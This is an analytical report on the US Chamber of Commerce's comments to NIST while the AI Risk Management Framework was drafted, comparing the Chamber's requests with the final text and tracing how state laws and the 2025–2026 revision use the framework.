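# The US Chamber of Commerce's comments on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, 2021–2022

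## How NIST wrote the framework and where the Chamber took part

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the first full version, AI RMF 1.0, on 26 January 2023. NIST works on measurement science and technical standards. It does not regulate companies, and use of the framework is voluntary.

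The US Chamber of Commerce commented on the framework while NIST was writing it. The Chamber is a private association that lobbies for American business and is not part of the Commerce Department. Its comments came from its technology policy division, the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC).

Congress ordered the framework in section 5301 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of the defense authorization act for 2021. NIST cited the section in a request for information (RFI), a public call for views, published on 29 July 2021 in the US government's official journal (Federal Register, 2021). NIST wrote that Congress had directed it to work with the private and public sectors on a voluntary framework. The law had therefore settled that there would be a framework, and that it would be voluntary, before the Chamber wrote its first letter.

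In the RFI, NIST listed eight attributes it wanted the framework to have. NIST would develop it openly and by consensus, write it in plain language, supply common definitions, and keep it adaptable to organizations of any size or sector. The framework should fit into a company's existing risk management, agree where possible with other approaches to AI risk, and stay open to updating. It should also be "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive", which NIST explained as providing a catalog of outcomes and approaches rather than one-size-fits-all requirements. NIST used its earlier Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework as models.

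### From the request to the finished text

NIST first gave the public until 19 August 2021 to answer the RFI, then extended the deadline to 15 September (NIST, 2021). It held its first workshop on 19–21 October. On 13 December it issued the *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (NIST, 2021), an eight-page outline of the approach, and took comments on it until 25 January 2022.

NIST published the initial draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on 17 March 2022 and held a second workshop at the end of that month. The second draft came out on 18 August, together with an early version of the Playbook, a companion guide of suggested actions. According to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022), the Playbook then covered only two of the framework's four functions. NIST held a third workshop on 18 and 19 October. The final text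 appeared in January 2023, as scheduled in the concept paper.

When NIST launched the framework, it announced that it had received about 400 sets of formal comments on draft versions from more than 240 organizations. In remarks at the launch, however, NIST gave 240 as the number of organizations it had heard from through every channel, including the RFI, the workshops and many small meetings. The 240 figure is therefore best read as a rough total for the whole process.

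The Chamber is on NIST's lists of comments for both drafts. *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) has about 90 entries, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Northrop Grumman and Germany's federal office for information security. *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has about 75, including ones from DeepMind, Visa, the Innocence Project and civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

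### The Chamber's filings

Michael Richards, C_TEC's policy director, signed the letters of September 2021 and April 2022. He still handled the subject in 2025, when he commented for the Chamber on a planned NIST standard for testing AI (Richards, 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*).

The letters build on AI principles that the Chamber published in September 2019, which Richards quoted to NIST several times. Under these principles, governments should be mindful of existing rules, avoid a patchwork of state and local AI policies, regulate in proportion to risk, and coordinate with one another so that different regimes can work together. The Chamber came to the process as a supporter, telling NIST that it had already been calling for an AI risk management framework.

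| Stage | NIST published | Comments due | Chamber's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFI | 29 July 2021 | 15 September 2021 | 15 September 2021 |
| Concept paper | 13 December 2021 | 25 January 2022 | No letter known |
| Initial draft | 17 March 2022 | 29 April 2022 | 29 April 2022 |
| Second draft and Playbook | 18 August 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 29 September 2022 |

Each of the Chamber's three known letters is dated the day comments were due. The Chamber posted the last one, *CTEC RFI Response RMF 9 29 22* (2022), on its website a day later. It is unclear whether the Chamber wrote to NIST about the concept paper, but other groups did. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, mentions its own response in a later letter. Baeza-Yates and Chen's *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*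 came from members of a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021) is the first and broadest of the letters. C_TEC answered seven of NIST's numbered questions and then discussed each of the eight attributes, which it said it "applauds and aligns with." It backed a voluntary framework and asked NIST to harmonize its terms with those that Congress, the European Commission and the engineers' body IEEE had already published. It wanted NIST to treat risks specific to AI, such as a model's performance drifting over time, separately from older risks that come with any move to digital systems. It also asked for example frameworks that industries with little experience of risk management could copy, and suggested that NIST help make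 AI work a profession with defined roles and training.

NIST had a draft by April 2022, and the second known letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Initial Draft* (2022), is closer to line editing. C_TEC objected to the word "accuracy" and wanted clearer statements about who is responsible for what and what "auditing" means. Its small, practical requests included adding decommissioning to the diagram of an AI system's life cycle and telling companies to have a contingency plan for switching a system off, so that the service it supports does not stop. C_TEC also asked NIST to explain how the framework relates to named international standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, which was then in draft. The September 2022 letter covers both the second draft and the Playbook.

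### What AI RMF 1.0 contains

The finished framework has two parts. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the first as a discussion of how organizations can frame AI risk and of who the framework is for. It also sets out what makes an AI system trustworthy, in seven characteristics:

- safety
- validity and reliability
- security and resilience
- protection of privacy
- explainability and interpretability
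- accountability and transparency
- fairness, with harmful bias kept under control

The second part, the Core, groups risk management under four functions, each divided into categories and then subcategories that name specific outcomes. Under Map, a bank that wants software to screen loan applications would establish the context by asking what the software is for, whom it affects, what could go wrong, and whether it is a better choice than the present process. Under Measure, the bank would analyze and track those risks, with numbers where possible. Under Manage, it would decide which risks to deal with first and how. Govern covers the policies, roles and habits that make the other three happen. It applies across the whole organization, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a single system at a particular stage of its life. NIST listed Govern last in the concept paper, explaining that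 it wanted to stress governance as a continual requirement, but put it first in AI RMF 1.0.

Profiles and the Playbook help organizations apply the Core. A profile is a version of the framework fitted to one use, sector or technology, and NIST invited organizations to write and share their own. The Playbook suggests ways to carry out the Core and, like the framework, is voluntary. The concept paper had also included "implementation tiers" for judging whether an organization's processes and resources were sufficient for the risks it faced, but NIST left them out of the initial draft and later versions.

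NIST calls the framework a living document. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has since posted a notice that it is revising the framework. In its 2021 letter, the Chamber had asked that, before starting any update, NIST take public comment on whether one was needed.

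### Comparing the requests with the result

The Chamber could request something that the 2020 Act or NIST's plan already contained, something new that a later text moved toward, or something that NIST left out.

The clearest example of the Chamber requesting something already decided is its endorsement of a voluntary framework. The endorsement came seven weeks after NIST had included the word "voluntary" in its list of attributes, and Congress had put it in the law before that. The Chamber also advised NIST to build on the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST had already named as a model. Such endorsements may still influence the agency if other commenters are pushing it the other way, but readers can't tell from the framework's text whether they did.

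The cases where NIST changed its approach are harder to interpret. In the RFI, NIST had separated "characteristics" of trustworthy AI, such as privacy and safety, from "principles", such as fairness and accountability. C_TEC found the distinction unclear and asked which of the two privacy was. The initial draft still sorted these qualities into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. AI RMF 1.0 has a single list of characteristics, which includes fairness and accountability. C_TEC had asked NIST to explain the distinction, but NIST eventually dropped it, which also removed the confusion the Chamber had complained about.

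C_TEC proposed policy prototyping for the framework, in which companies and officials try out a draft policy together before anyone adopts it. It pointed to a European trial of an AI risk assessment framework as an example. NIST's account of how it developed AI RMF 1.0 lists the RFI, workshops, comment rounds, public forums and small meetings, but no such trial.

Even a close match between a request and a later text is weak evidence that the request caused the change, mainly because so many groups asked for the same things. C_TEC and ITI (2022) asked NIST on the same day for a stronger connection between the AI framework and its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. ITI later wrote that it was happy to see some of its feedback in the second draft. The ACLU (2022), whose interests differ from those of a technology trade group, also credited NIST with changes that reflected feedback on the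 initial draft. Several organizations could each be partly right in claiming the same edit. NIST had also already planned some additions, announcing in the initial draft that it intended to build out the remaining sections by January 2023.

Shared wording is better evidence, and one sentence from the Chamber's September 2021 letter reappeared almost whole in NIST's concept paper three months later. The Chamber had written that a voluntary consensus framework could build and protect the "trust at the heart of AI-driven systems and business models". NIST changed "consensus" to "consensus-driven" and added a word near the end. Either NIST copied the sentence from the Chamber's letter or both took it from a common source. A common source is possible because trade associations and their member companies often share drafts.

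NIST also borrowed from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The institute's *Response to the request for Information* describes the difficulty of evaluating effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". NIST put that passage in the concept paper, on the same page as the Chamber's sentence, keeping the reference to catastrophic risks but cutting the words "or even existential". In the executive summary of AI RMF 1.0, the phrase became a much blander remark that risks can be long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localized. The Chamber's sentence has no counterpart there. The borrowing shows that NIST staff read the letters closely and reused what they found helpful. It is poor evidence that the Chamber had special access, or that wording in the December 2021 concept paper would still matter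 in the January 2023 framework.

NIST could have resolved much of this by explaining its choices, but it appears never to have done so comment by comment. It promised in the RFI to make the comments public, and it posted those on the two drafts, but its pages for them include no replies. A US agency must respond to the significant points people raise when it issues a binding regulation through public comment, but not when it issues voluntary guidance.

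## Whether the framework would stay voluntary

Congress and NIST had agreed on a voluntary framework before the Chamber's first letter, but that did not settle how much pressure companies would feel to use it. Guidance can become de facto regulation if it is officially voluntary but hard to refuse once laws, regulators, courts or customers rely on it. The Chamber did not use the term "de facto regulation" in its three known letters, but several of its requests make the most sense as attempts to prevent it.

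### The 2021 case for a flexible framework

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce mainly argued that AI has too many uses for one set of rules. In September 2021 it told NIST that a prescriptive, one-size-fits-all framework was "particularly ill-suited" to AI. It wrote that many promising uses improve business processes and pose little risk to individuals. It thought the European Commission's draft AI Act had flaws but was right to regulate such uses lightly.

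NIST already agreed with most of this and had used the phrase "one-size-fits-all" itself in the Federal Register notice. The letter's only statistic comes from a C_TEC report, in which 54% of respondents agreed that open source tools and frameworks facilitated by government could help new AI technologies develop. This adds little support, because respondents could hold that view and still prefer binding rules.

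C_TEC also complained of a growing patchwork of local, state, federal and international rules, which it said made AI risk harder to manage. It saw international standards as a way to align those rules. But it skipped the sixth question in the RFI, where NIST asked how existing regulatory requirements relate to the use of AI standards and frameworks. That was the natural place to explain how a voluntary framework might become an obligation.

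C_TEC's most specific request was that NIST not duplicate the standards that financial companies already follow. It referred NIST to SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter on model risk. A bank following SR 11-7 checks that a model's design and data suit its purpose, monitors the model in use, and compares its outputs with actual outcomes. For software that screens loan applicants, the last step would mean checking whether the people it rated as safe repaid their loans. C_TEC suggested that NIST consider borrowing such principles for AI outside finance.

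SR 11-7 is an awkward model for the Chamber, which wanted guidance to stay optional. It was guidance, not law, but bank examiners used it when judging how banks managed their models, so banks had little room to ignore it. That made it close to de facto regulation. The Chamber seems to have accepted this in banking, an industry used to close supervision, and to have objected only to a second layer on top of it.

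Another passage shows more concern that guidance would become rules. C_TEC urged NIST not to define "premature requirements" around ideas such as explainability, auditability and "error-free algorithms", which it considered aspirational. It warned that doing so would add unnecessary burdens and could stifle innovation. This warning is persuasive only if companies would have to comply in practice, because a definition in a voluntary document puts no burden on a company that is free to ignore it.

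The policy prototyping that C_TEC proposed would have given NIST some evidence on this. Participants could also have seen how the framework fitted with corporate ethics codes, certification programs and voluntary standards. A trial might have shown what the framework would cost a small company, but it could not have shown how state legislatures would later use it.

### Doubts about relying on volunteers

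Some computer scientists had the opposite concern. Writing about NIST's concept paper, Baeza-Yates, Chen and five colleagues understood the wish for flexibility but doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough to create trust. They quoted the sentence from the concept paper that also appears in the Chamber's letter.

They proposed sorting AI systems into levels, with stricter risk management at higher levels. Systems that could endanger human life would be at the top, followed by those in regulated areas such as hiring, credit and housing. A system with a million customers would need more safeguards than one with few. They wanted NIST to set more prescriptive standards for the high levels, including standards for testing and for giving people a way to challenge decisions that harmed them. If NIST could not require specific tasks, they thought organizations should at least disclose which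 conditions for their level they had failed to meet.

They reasoned that the company deciding to use an AI system often gains from faster decisions, while other people bear much of the risk. They compared this with food and medicines, which consumers cannot easily check for dangers and for which governments set standards.

The Chamber also wanted companies to treat high-risk and low-risk uses differently, so the two sides differed little over tools such as AI that sorts invoices. They disagreed about whether companies would do enough about high-risk uses voluntarily. The Chamber offered no evidence that they would, and the computer scientists argued from an analogy rather than data. NIST was a poor place to settle the question because it cannot enforce requirements on companies. Binding rules for hiring software would have to come from a legislature or a regulator.

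### The warnings of April 2022

Once NIST had a draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce used sharper language, urging it not to "stray too far and make policy judgments", which would affect how organizations could adopt the framework while AI regulation was still developing. C_TEC also told NIST not to replicate regulatory standards, and wanted a framework flexible enough for organizations to add whatever standards regulators eventually set. A company selling hiring software in Illinois and Germany could then use the same risk process in both places, with different legal requirements in each.

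C_TEC said that the draft's "technical characteristics" were generally policy considerations. NIST had used that heading in the initial draft for accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience to attack, which are strange examples of policy judgments. How accurate a medical test has to be is partly a policy question, but measuring its accuracy is mostly a technical one. Fairness, which NIST had listed separately as a guiding principle, would have been a stronger example.

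In a passage about auditing, C_TEC also asked for a disclaimer to ensure that the framework was "law and regulation agnostic". NIST had already written in the RFI and the concept paper that the framework should be "law- and regulation-agnostic", so that organizations could operate under whatever domestic or international law applied to them. Six weeks before the Chamber's letter, NIST made this a separate item in the initial draft's list of attributes.

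C_TEC may have overlooked this, or it may have wanted something stronger than a stated aim. NIST could have written, for example, that nobody should treat failure to follow the framework as evidence of wrongdoing. But C_TEC proposed no wording, so it is hard to tell what would have satisfied it.

In the initial draft, NIST also wrote that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system, and that it was not "a compliance mechanism to be used in isolation". Both statements come closer than "agnostic" to ruling out particular uses of the text by a regulator or customer.

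### Choice and existing law in AI RMF 1.0

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes the framework as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Organizations may apply all of the categories and subcategories or select from them, and NIST says the actions in the Core are not a checklist. On these points, the framework was the kind of document the Chamber had supported and NIST had promised in 2021.

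NIST added the term "rights-preserving," which appears in neither the RFI's list of attributes nor the Chamber's letters. Although NIST kept the framework neutral about law, the term commits it to a value, if only in general terms.

The outcome on the disclaimer is harder to judge. NIST kept "law- and regulation-agnostic" as the ninth item in *Appendix D*, a list of attributes at the back of the framework, with the same explanation as in the initial draft, but did not turn it into a separate disclaimer in the main text. It also dropped the initial draft's two firmer statements, about certification and compliance. The finished framework therefore gives companies slightly less protection on this point than the draft the Chamber was criticizing.

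NIST writes in the appendix that the listed attributes "have remained intact" since work began. That is true of "voluntary", "non-prescriptive" and "law- and regulation-agnostic", but NIST added "pro-innovation" to the first item after the initial draft. In all three letters, the Chamber had asked NIST to support innovation or avoid stifling it. The new word fits that request, although it does not change what organizations are meant to do.

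The passage on risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear, matters more in practice. NIST does not prescribe a level. It tells organizations to follow existing regulations and guidelines in their sector or profession, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance where there are none. A bank would start from its existing model-risk rules and use the NIST framework alongside them. NIST does not name SR 11-7 there, but the effect is close to what C_TEC wanted for financial companies. In September 2022 the Chamber also supported letting organizations define their own risk tolerance, as NIST already had in the initial draft.

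The framework is agnostic about the law but still addresses legal requirements. Under the first subcategory of Govern, an organization understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI. Under Map, it does similar work for laws specific to the place and purpose of a particular system. NIST leaves the content of those laws to others, much as C_TEC had suggested with its idea of plugging in outside standards.

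This looseness makes the framework harder to use as a legal standard. Choi (2024), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, argues that NIST has retreated from traditional engineering standards toward permissive, open-ended frameworks, and that this undercuts the hope that NIST standards could establish what counts as reasonable care in software safety. A framework that lets a company choose its own risk tolerance gives a court little clear guidance on whether the company took reasonable care. That should reassure companies worried about lawsuits for ignoring the framework, but it is less welcome to those hoping to prove in court that they did enough.

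### How laws and regulators use the framework

Even a strong disclaimer would have bound only NIST. State legislatures can cite any document, and some have cited the framework. Their laws can either give a company a legal benefit for following the framework or require the company to follow it.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives companies a legal benefit for following NIST's guidance but does not require them to follow it. The act bans certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company accused of a violation has a defense if it found the problem through its own internal review and also substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognized framework.

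Colorado went further in its 2024 AI law, which required companies to run a risk management program if they used AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans and housing. The law made the NIST framework one basis for judging whether that program was reasonable. Companies could instead use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or another framework at least as demanding. The law also gave a defense to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with one of these frameworks.

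Colorado's law required companies to manage risk, and following the NIST framework was one way to comply. This is closer to de facto regulation than the Texas defense, because a company that had to adopt some framework might well choose the one the law named, especially if it was free. Colorado's legislature later postponed the start of the law from February to June 2026 and kept debating its terms. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how a state can use the framework than as a guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

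Colorado's legislature had the power to impose duties, and it chose several of the areas that the computer scientists had wanted NIST to treat more strictly. States that cite a common framework reduce the patchwork of rules the Chamber had complained about, because a company can use much of one risk program in several states. The Chamber wanted harmonized rules and a framework without legal weight, but it cannot fully have both when states harmonize by citing NIST.

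The federal government came closest to a mandate under President Biden. In an October 2023 executive order, he directed the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. He also directed officials to then take steps toward making appropriate parts of those guidelines mandatory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before agencies had taken those steps. The order is the best evidence that the Chamber was realistic to worry that a voluntary framework could lead to requirements.

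Since November 2026, examiners of national banks have been instructed to review AI through a bank's existing practices for model risk, compliance and operations, not as a separate category of risk. Banks do not have to set a separate risk appetite for AI. This is close to the request the Chamber's C_TEC made in 2021 that NIST leave room for the rules banks already had.

### The Chamber's later position and the revision

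The Chamber did not oppose all regulation of AI. In March 2023, about six weeks after NIST published the framework, a commission that the Chamber had set up called for risk-based regulation. In the 2021 letter, C_TEC had similarly noted with approval that Canada and the European Commission were separating high-risk from low-risk uses so that regulators could concentrate on the high-risk ones. The Chamber believed that lawmakers should decide what to require and that NIST should help companies manage risk without setting requirements itself.

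The Chamber has kept to that view of NIST's role. In September 2025, commenting on NIST's planned standard for testing AI, Richards praised a process that could lead to "robust, voluntary standards grounded in industry expertise". By then the White House had begun to put a different kind of pressure on the framework.

NIST had planned to review the framework by 2028, with formal input from the AI community. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought a revision forward and named the subjects NIST must remove.

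The main text of AI RMF 1.0 does not name misinformation or climate change, but it devotes a whole category under Govern to diversity, equity and inclusion. A narrow revision would have to rewrite or remove that category, and a broader one might also change the subcategory on the environmental impact of training AI models. Although C_TEC's example was weak, its warning about policy judgments now looks better than it did in 2022, because an agency that writes contested values into technical guidance gives a later administration a reason to reopen it. But the White House's instruction is also a policy judgment, and following it will not make the framework neutral.

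Industry groups have mainly tried to limit the changes. On 12 February 2026, ten of them wrote to Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, asking him to preserve the framework's core structure and functions. According to BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026), the signatories included ITI, the American Bankers Association and associations for software, car and consumer electronics companies. They called the framework "robust, flexible, voluntary, and risk-based" and noted that companies had invested heavily in implementing it. They did not object to the "targeted modifications" the department was preparing.

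The Chamber is not among the ten groups that signed the letter. Its absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since the groups asked for the same qualities it had supported since 2021, and an association can stay off a joint letter for many reasons. The letter also shows how far business opinion had moved from fearing what a voluntary framework might become to fearing its loss. Companies that had built their risk programs around the framework stood to lose if NIST changed it too much.

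In August 2026, NIST still listed the revised version as in progress on its website. The revision could have legal as well as practical effects. Colorado's 2024 law referred to the latest version of the framework, and Texas law refers to the most recent version of the generative AI profile. NIST can therefore change what a company must do to qualify for a legal defense by rewriting either document, without a vote in any state legislature.

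## How AI risk should be defined and measured

NIST lets each organization set its own risk tolerance, so a great deal depends on what the organization counts as a risk and how it measures risk. Most of the Chamber's technical requests concern those two choices. ITI, a technology trade association, made several of the same requests, sometimes in nearly the same words.

### Shared definitions

In 2021 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted NIST to reuse published definitions, such as one from the UK's data protection regulator, because competing definitions complicate work for companies that operate in several countries. It also worried that federal agencies and states would each define AI differently. NIST had already listed common definitions among the framework's attributes in the Federal Register (2021), but had not yet chosen them.

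NIST's initial draft described AI as "algorithmic processes that learn from data in an automated or semi-automated manner". That definition could cover a simple sales forecast in a spreadsheet but would exclude a system built entirely from rules that experts wrote. The second draft instead defined an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, can generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. NIST adapted this definition from the OECD and an ISO/IEC standard, and kept almost the same wording in AI RMF 1.0.

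The Chamber wanted this kind of harmonizing, although the OECD was not among its examples. Another trade group, the Association of Test Publishers, which represents companies that make tests for schools and employers, thought NIST had partly adopted its proposal. In *ATP at Odds with the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, the association says "generate outputs" means much the same as its phrase "reach outcomes". But NIST credits the OECD and ISO/IEC, which are more likely sources. The association still objected that NIST had not excluded ordinary software that automates manual tasks. A program that marks multiple-choice tests from a fixed answer key might therefore count as AI.

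NIST also changed its definition of risk. The initial draft defined risk only in terms of harm, while AI RMF 1.0 defines it as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, good or bad. NIST adapted the new definition from ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, after ITI asked it to align its terms with that standard.

Even with a shared definition of risk, a company still has to work out which risks to look for. In April 2022 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that NIST's focus on a system's characteristics could obscure the specific risks the system posed. ITI had asked in 2021 whether NIST was building a trustworthiness framework or a risk management framework. Both concerns were reasonable, because a face recognition system can be accurate, secure and well documented and still do harm if a government uses it to track protesters. NIST kept the characteristics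 at the center of the framework, but dropped the initial draft's claim that trustworthiness and risk are "inversely related" and now says only that improving trustworthiness can reduce risk.

### Links to other frameworks and standards

NIST had written that the AI framework would fill gaps specific to AI, so companies needed to know where the coverage of NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks ended. ITI and the Chamber both wanted a stronger connection between the frameworks, and ITI suggested a diagram of the overlap or a crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another. In its comments on the second draft, ITI acknowledged a new reference to the Privacy Framework but still found the role of the Cybersecurity Framework unclear.

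In an appendix to AI RMF 1.0, NIST explains that its Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework may inform security and privacy work under the Map, Measure and Manage functions, but it provides no diagram or crosswalk. A hospital worried about theft of the patient records behind its model would learn that the Cybersecurity Framework is relevant, but not which parts to use.

The Association of Test Publishers was more critical. It had wanted NIST to copy the structure of the two earlier frameworks so that organizations could check themselves against all three together, and it concluded that the three share "no common foundation". This is too strong, because all three describe outcomes and group them into functions, categories and subcategories. But the functions differ. For example, the Cybersecurity Framework has separate functions for responding to an incident and recovering from it,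 while NIST put both under Manage in the AI framework. ITI had asked several times for a separate "Respond" function.

Besides ISO/IEC 23894, C_TEC wanted NIST to relate the framework to two other international standards, ISO/IEC 5338 on AI life cycles and IEEE 7000 on ethical concerns in system design. It said that companies operating globally need their risk processes to match. ITI drew some of these connections itself, matching the framework's Measure function to what ISO/IEC calls risk assessment and its Manage function to risk treatment.

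AI RMF 1.0 takes many definitions from ISO documents but does not discuss any of the three standards C_TEC named. Both drafts had compared the framework's list of characteristics with OECD principles, the proposed EU AI Act and a US executive order, but NIST removed the comparison from the final version. C_TEC had used it to argue that NIST's terms did not match existing policy. NIST may simply have wanted to put such material elsewhere. It had said in August 2022 that its planned online resource center could include crosswalks.

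### Unsettled concepts and trade-offs

C_TEC wanted NIST to start with concrete harms, such as unlawful discrimination, instead of "premature requirements" on ideas like explainability and auditability. NIST had expected from the beginning that some aspects of trustworthiness would be too undeveloped to include in the first version of the framework.

NIST included explainability among the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and one Measure subcategory has organizations explain, validate and document their models. NIST also removed a caution from the initial draft that called one way of dealing with interpretability problems "an open area of research". The framework does not list auditability as a characteristic or ask for error-free algorithms. Companies can skip any subcategory, so explainability is not a requirement, but NIST gave it more weight than the Chamber had wanted.

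C_TEC also asked NIST to discuss how organizations should weigh characteristics that conflict, such as privacy and explainability. It argued that attackers could copy a model more easily if rules forced developers to reveal details of its training data or algorithm. This example better illustrates a conflict between explainability and security, because an attacker can copy a model without learning anything about the people in its training data. ITI gave a clearer example involving privacy. A fair and robust model may need huge, representative datasets, but under privacy principles companies should collect as little personal data as they can.

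The initial draft mentioned trade-offs between characteristics only in general terms. In AI RMF 1.0, NIST identifies trade-offs between interpretability and privacy, and between accuracy and interpretability. It also notes that when data are sparse, protecting privacy can reduce accuracy, which can in turn affect fairness. NIST does not tell organizations which characteristic to favor. It says that measuring a trade-off cannot settle it, and that organizations should make the choice openly and be able to justify it. The framework includes the discussion C_TEC had requested, but not the "helpful formula" for weighing privacy that ITI had hoped for.

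### Avoiding, reducing and ranking risks

In the Federal Register notice, NIST defined responding to a risk as avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to "avoiding", which it called "an infeasible metric for any technology" because AI can give wrong results even when its data contain no errors. It wanted NIST to focus on mitigation.

C_TEC seems to have misunderstood what avoiding a risk means. In risk management, it usually means not starting, or giving up, the activity that would create the risk. For example, an employer avoids a risk when it decides not to buy a hiring tool because it cannot test the tool for discrimination. NIST had listed avoidance as one of five options and had not told anyone to eliminate all risk. In April 2022, ITI used the same list, without objecting to it, to describe ordinary cybersecurity practice.

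AI RMF 1.0 kept the word "avoiding". Under subcategory Manage 1.3, organizations plan responses to high-priority risks, and their options "can include mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting". NIST also writes that development and deployment of a system that presents unacceptable risk should stop safely until the organization can manage the risk sufficiently. The Chamber had more success with its underlying concern. In the second draft, NIST added a warning that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive because nobody can prevent every failure. The warning remained in the final text.

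Companies that cannot remove every risk need to decide which ones deserve the most attention. C_TEC called sorting uses of AI into low and high risk "risk triage". ITI wanted criteria that companies could apply themselves and opposed NIST labeling particular uses or whole sectors as high-risk. It also asked NIST to distinguish systems that affect people from those that do not, such as systems that analyze weather data for other machines.

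NIST used the phrase "risk triage" in the second draft and AI RMF 1.0 but never set up tiers. It told organizations to treat the highest risks most urgently and thoroughly, and suggested that low-risk uses may need less priority. In the final text, it added a distinction much like ITI's. Systems that interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment, may start with lower priority. But NIST warned that even these systems can affect safety or society.

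The Association of Test Publishers, which was working with the Chamber on AI risk management, was right that the final text had no system of low, moderate and high risk tiers. It was less fair to say that NIST had basically ignored its comments on risk. As evidence, it quoted NIST's remark that risks can be long- or short-term and high- or low-impact, but NIST was describing how risks vary, not proposing a way to sort them. Tiers would have made the framework easier to apply consistently. They would also have required NIST to decide which tier hiring software or medical triage belonged in, and the Chamber had told NIST not to make policy judgments.

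### Risks that companies cannot measure

In 2021 C_TEC asked NIST to acknowledge that organizations cannot identify or measure every AI risk, and that this limitation should not hold back innovation. It also asked for guidance on reasonable steps to take when measurement fails. ITI had made the same request a week earlier in almost the same words. The two letters also describe policy prototyping almost identically, so the groups may have shared a draft.

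ITI returned to the point in April 2022, asking NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk does not make the risk "high or infinite". NIST did not include this in the second draft, so ITI asked again. It also wanted a sentence on the lack of industry consensus about "robust and verifiable measurement methods". Both ideas appear in AI RMF 1.0, the second in nearly ITI's wording. The timing and phrasing make ITI's letter a likely source, though they do not prove influence. The Chamber shared the original aim but did not repeat the request in either of its 2022 letters.

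NIST made an important change to ITI's idea by writing that failure to measure a risk does not imply "either a high or low risk". Neither a company nor its critics can therefore treat missing data as evidence about a system's safety. It was sensible of NIST not to adopt the Chamber's broader claim that unmeasured risk should not restrain innovation, because some risks that are hard to measure may also be severe.

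Under Measure 1.1 of the NIST framework, organizations document the risks and characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. Under Measure 3.2, they consider ways to track risks for which good metrics do not yet exist. A company that cannot estimate how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would record that gap, and might then track user complaints and reported incidents. Managers can question this record later, but it falls short of the guidance C_TEC had requested on reducing unmeasured risks.

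NIST wanted operators to assess unintended as well as intended impacts. In September 2022 C_TEC said these assessments could take many resources and produce "no concrete outcome", and asked for further guidance. NIST kept the task in AI RMF 1.0, telling organizations to identify and track "unanticipated" risks regularly, partly by comparing intended with actual performance.

### Testing the objection to "accuracy"

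In April 2022, C_TEC asked NIST to replace "accuracy" with "predictive accuracy" in its list of characteristics. It also asked NIST to remove "accuracy" from the Measure function, saying the term was "misleading and could perpetuate problematic algorithms". It proposed "metric approved for use for the algorithm" instead, and said developers should be able to defend the metric they chose.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure. Suppose, for example, 10,000 people take a screening test for a condition that 1% of them have. Model A classifies everyone as healthy. Model B finds most of the cases but also raises some false alarms.

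| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 0 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 99% | About 95% |
| Recall (share of cases found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who have the condition) | None flagged | About 15% |

Model A is more accurate but useless, because it misses every case. A hospital that compared the models on accuracy alone would choose it, so C_TEC was right about the danger.

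Its criticism of NIST's draft was weaker, because NIST had not treated accuracy as only the share of right answers. NIST listed false positive and false negative rates, precision and recall among the standard measures, and any hospital that checked recall would have rejected Model A. NIST also wrote that the acceptable threshold depends heavily on context.

Calling the measure "predictive accuracy" would not have helped with this problem, since Model A would also be right about 99% of new patients from the same population. The new name would instead have drawn attention to how a model performs on new cases. NIST had defined accuracy as how well a model captures a relationship in its training data, and a model can fit that data closely but fail on new cases. However, NIST had already mentioned checking for this kind of failure.

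C_TEC's other proposal, a metric suited to the algorithm, is better because it would let the hospital use recall and precision. But C_TEC did not say who would approve the metric, and the right choice depends more on the use than on the algorithm. Missing a treatable cancer is far worse than missing a spam email, even if similar algorithms are used to detect both. Even with recall and precision, someone must decide whether finding 90 cases is worth alarming 495 healthy people.

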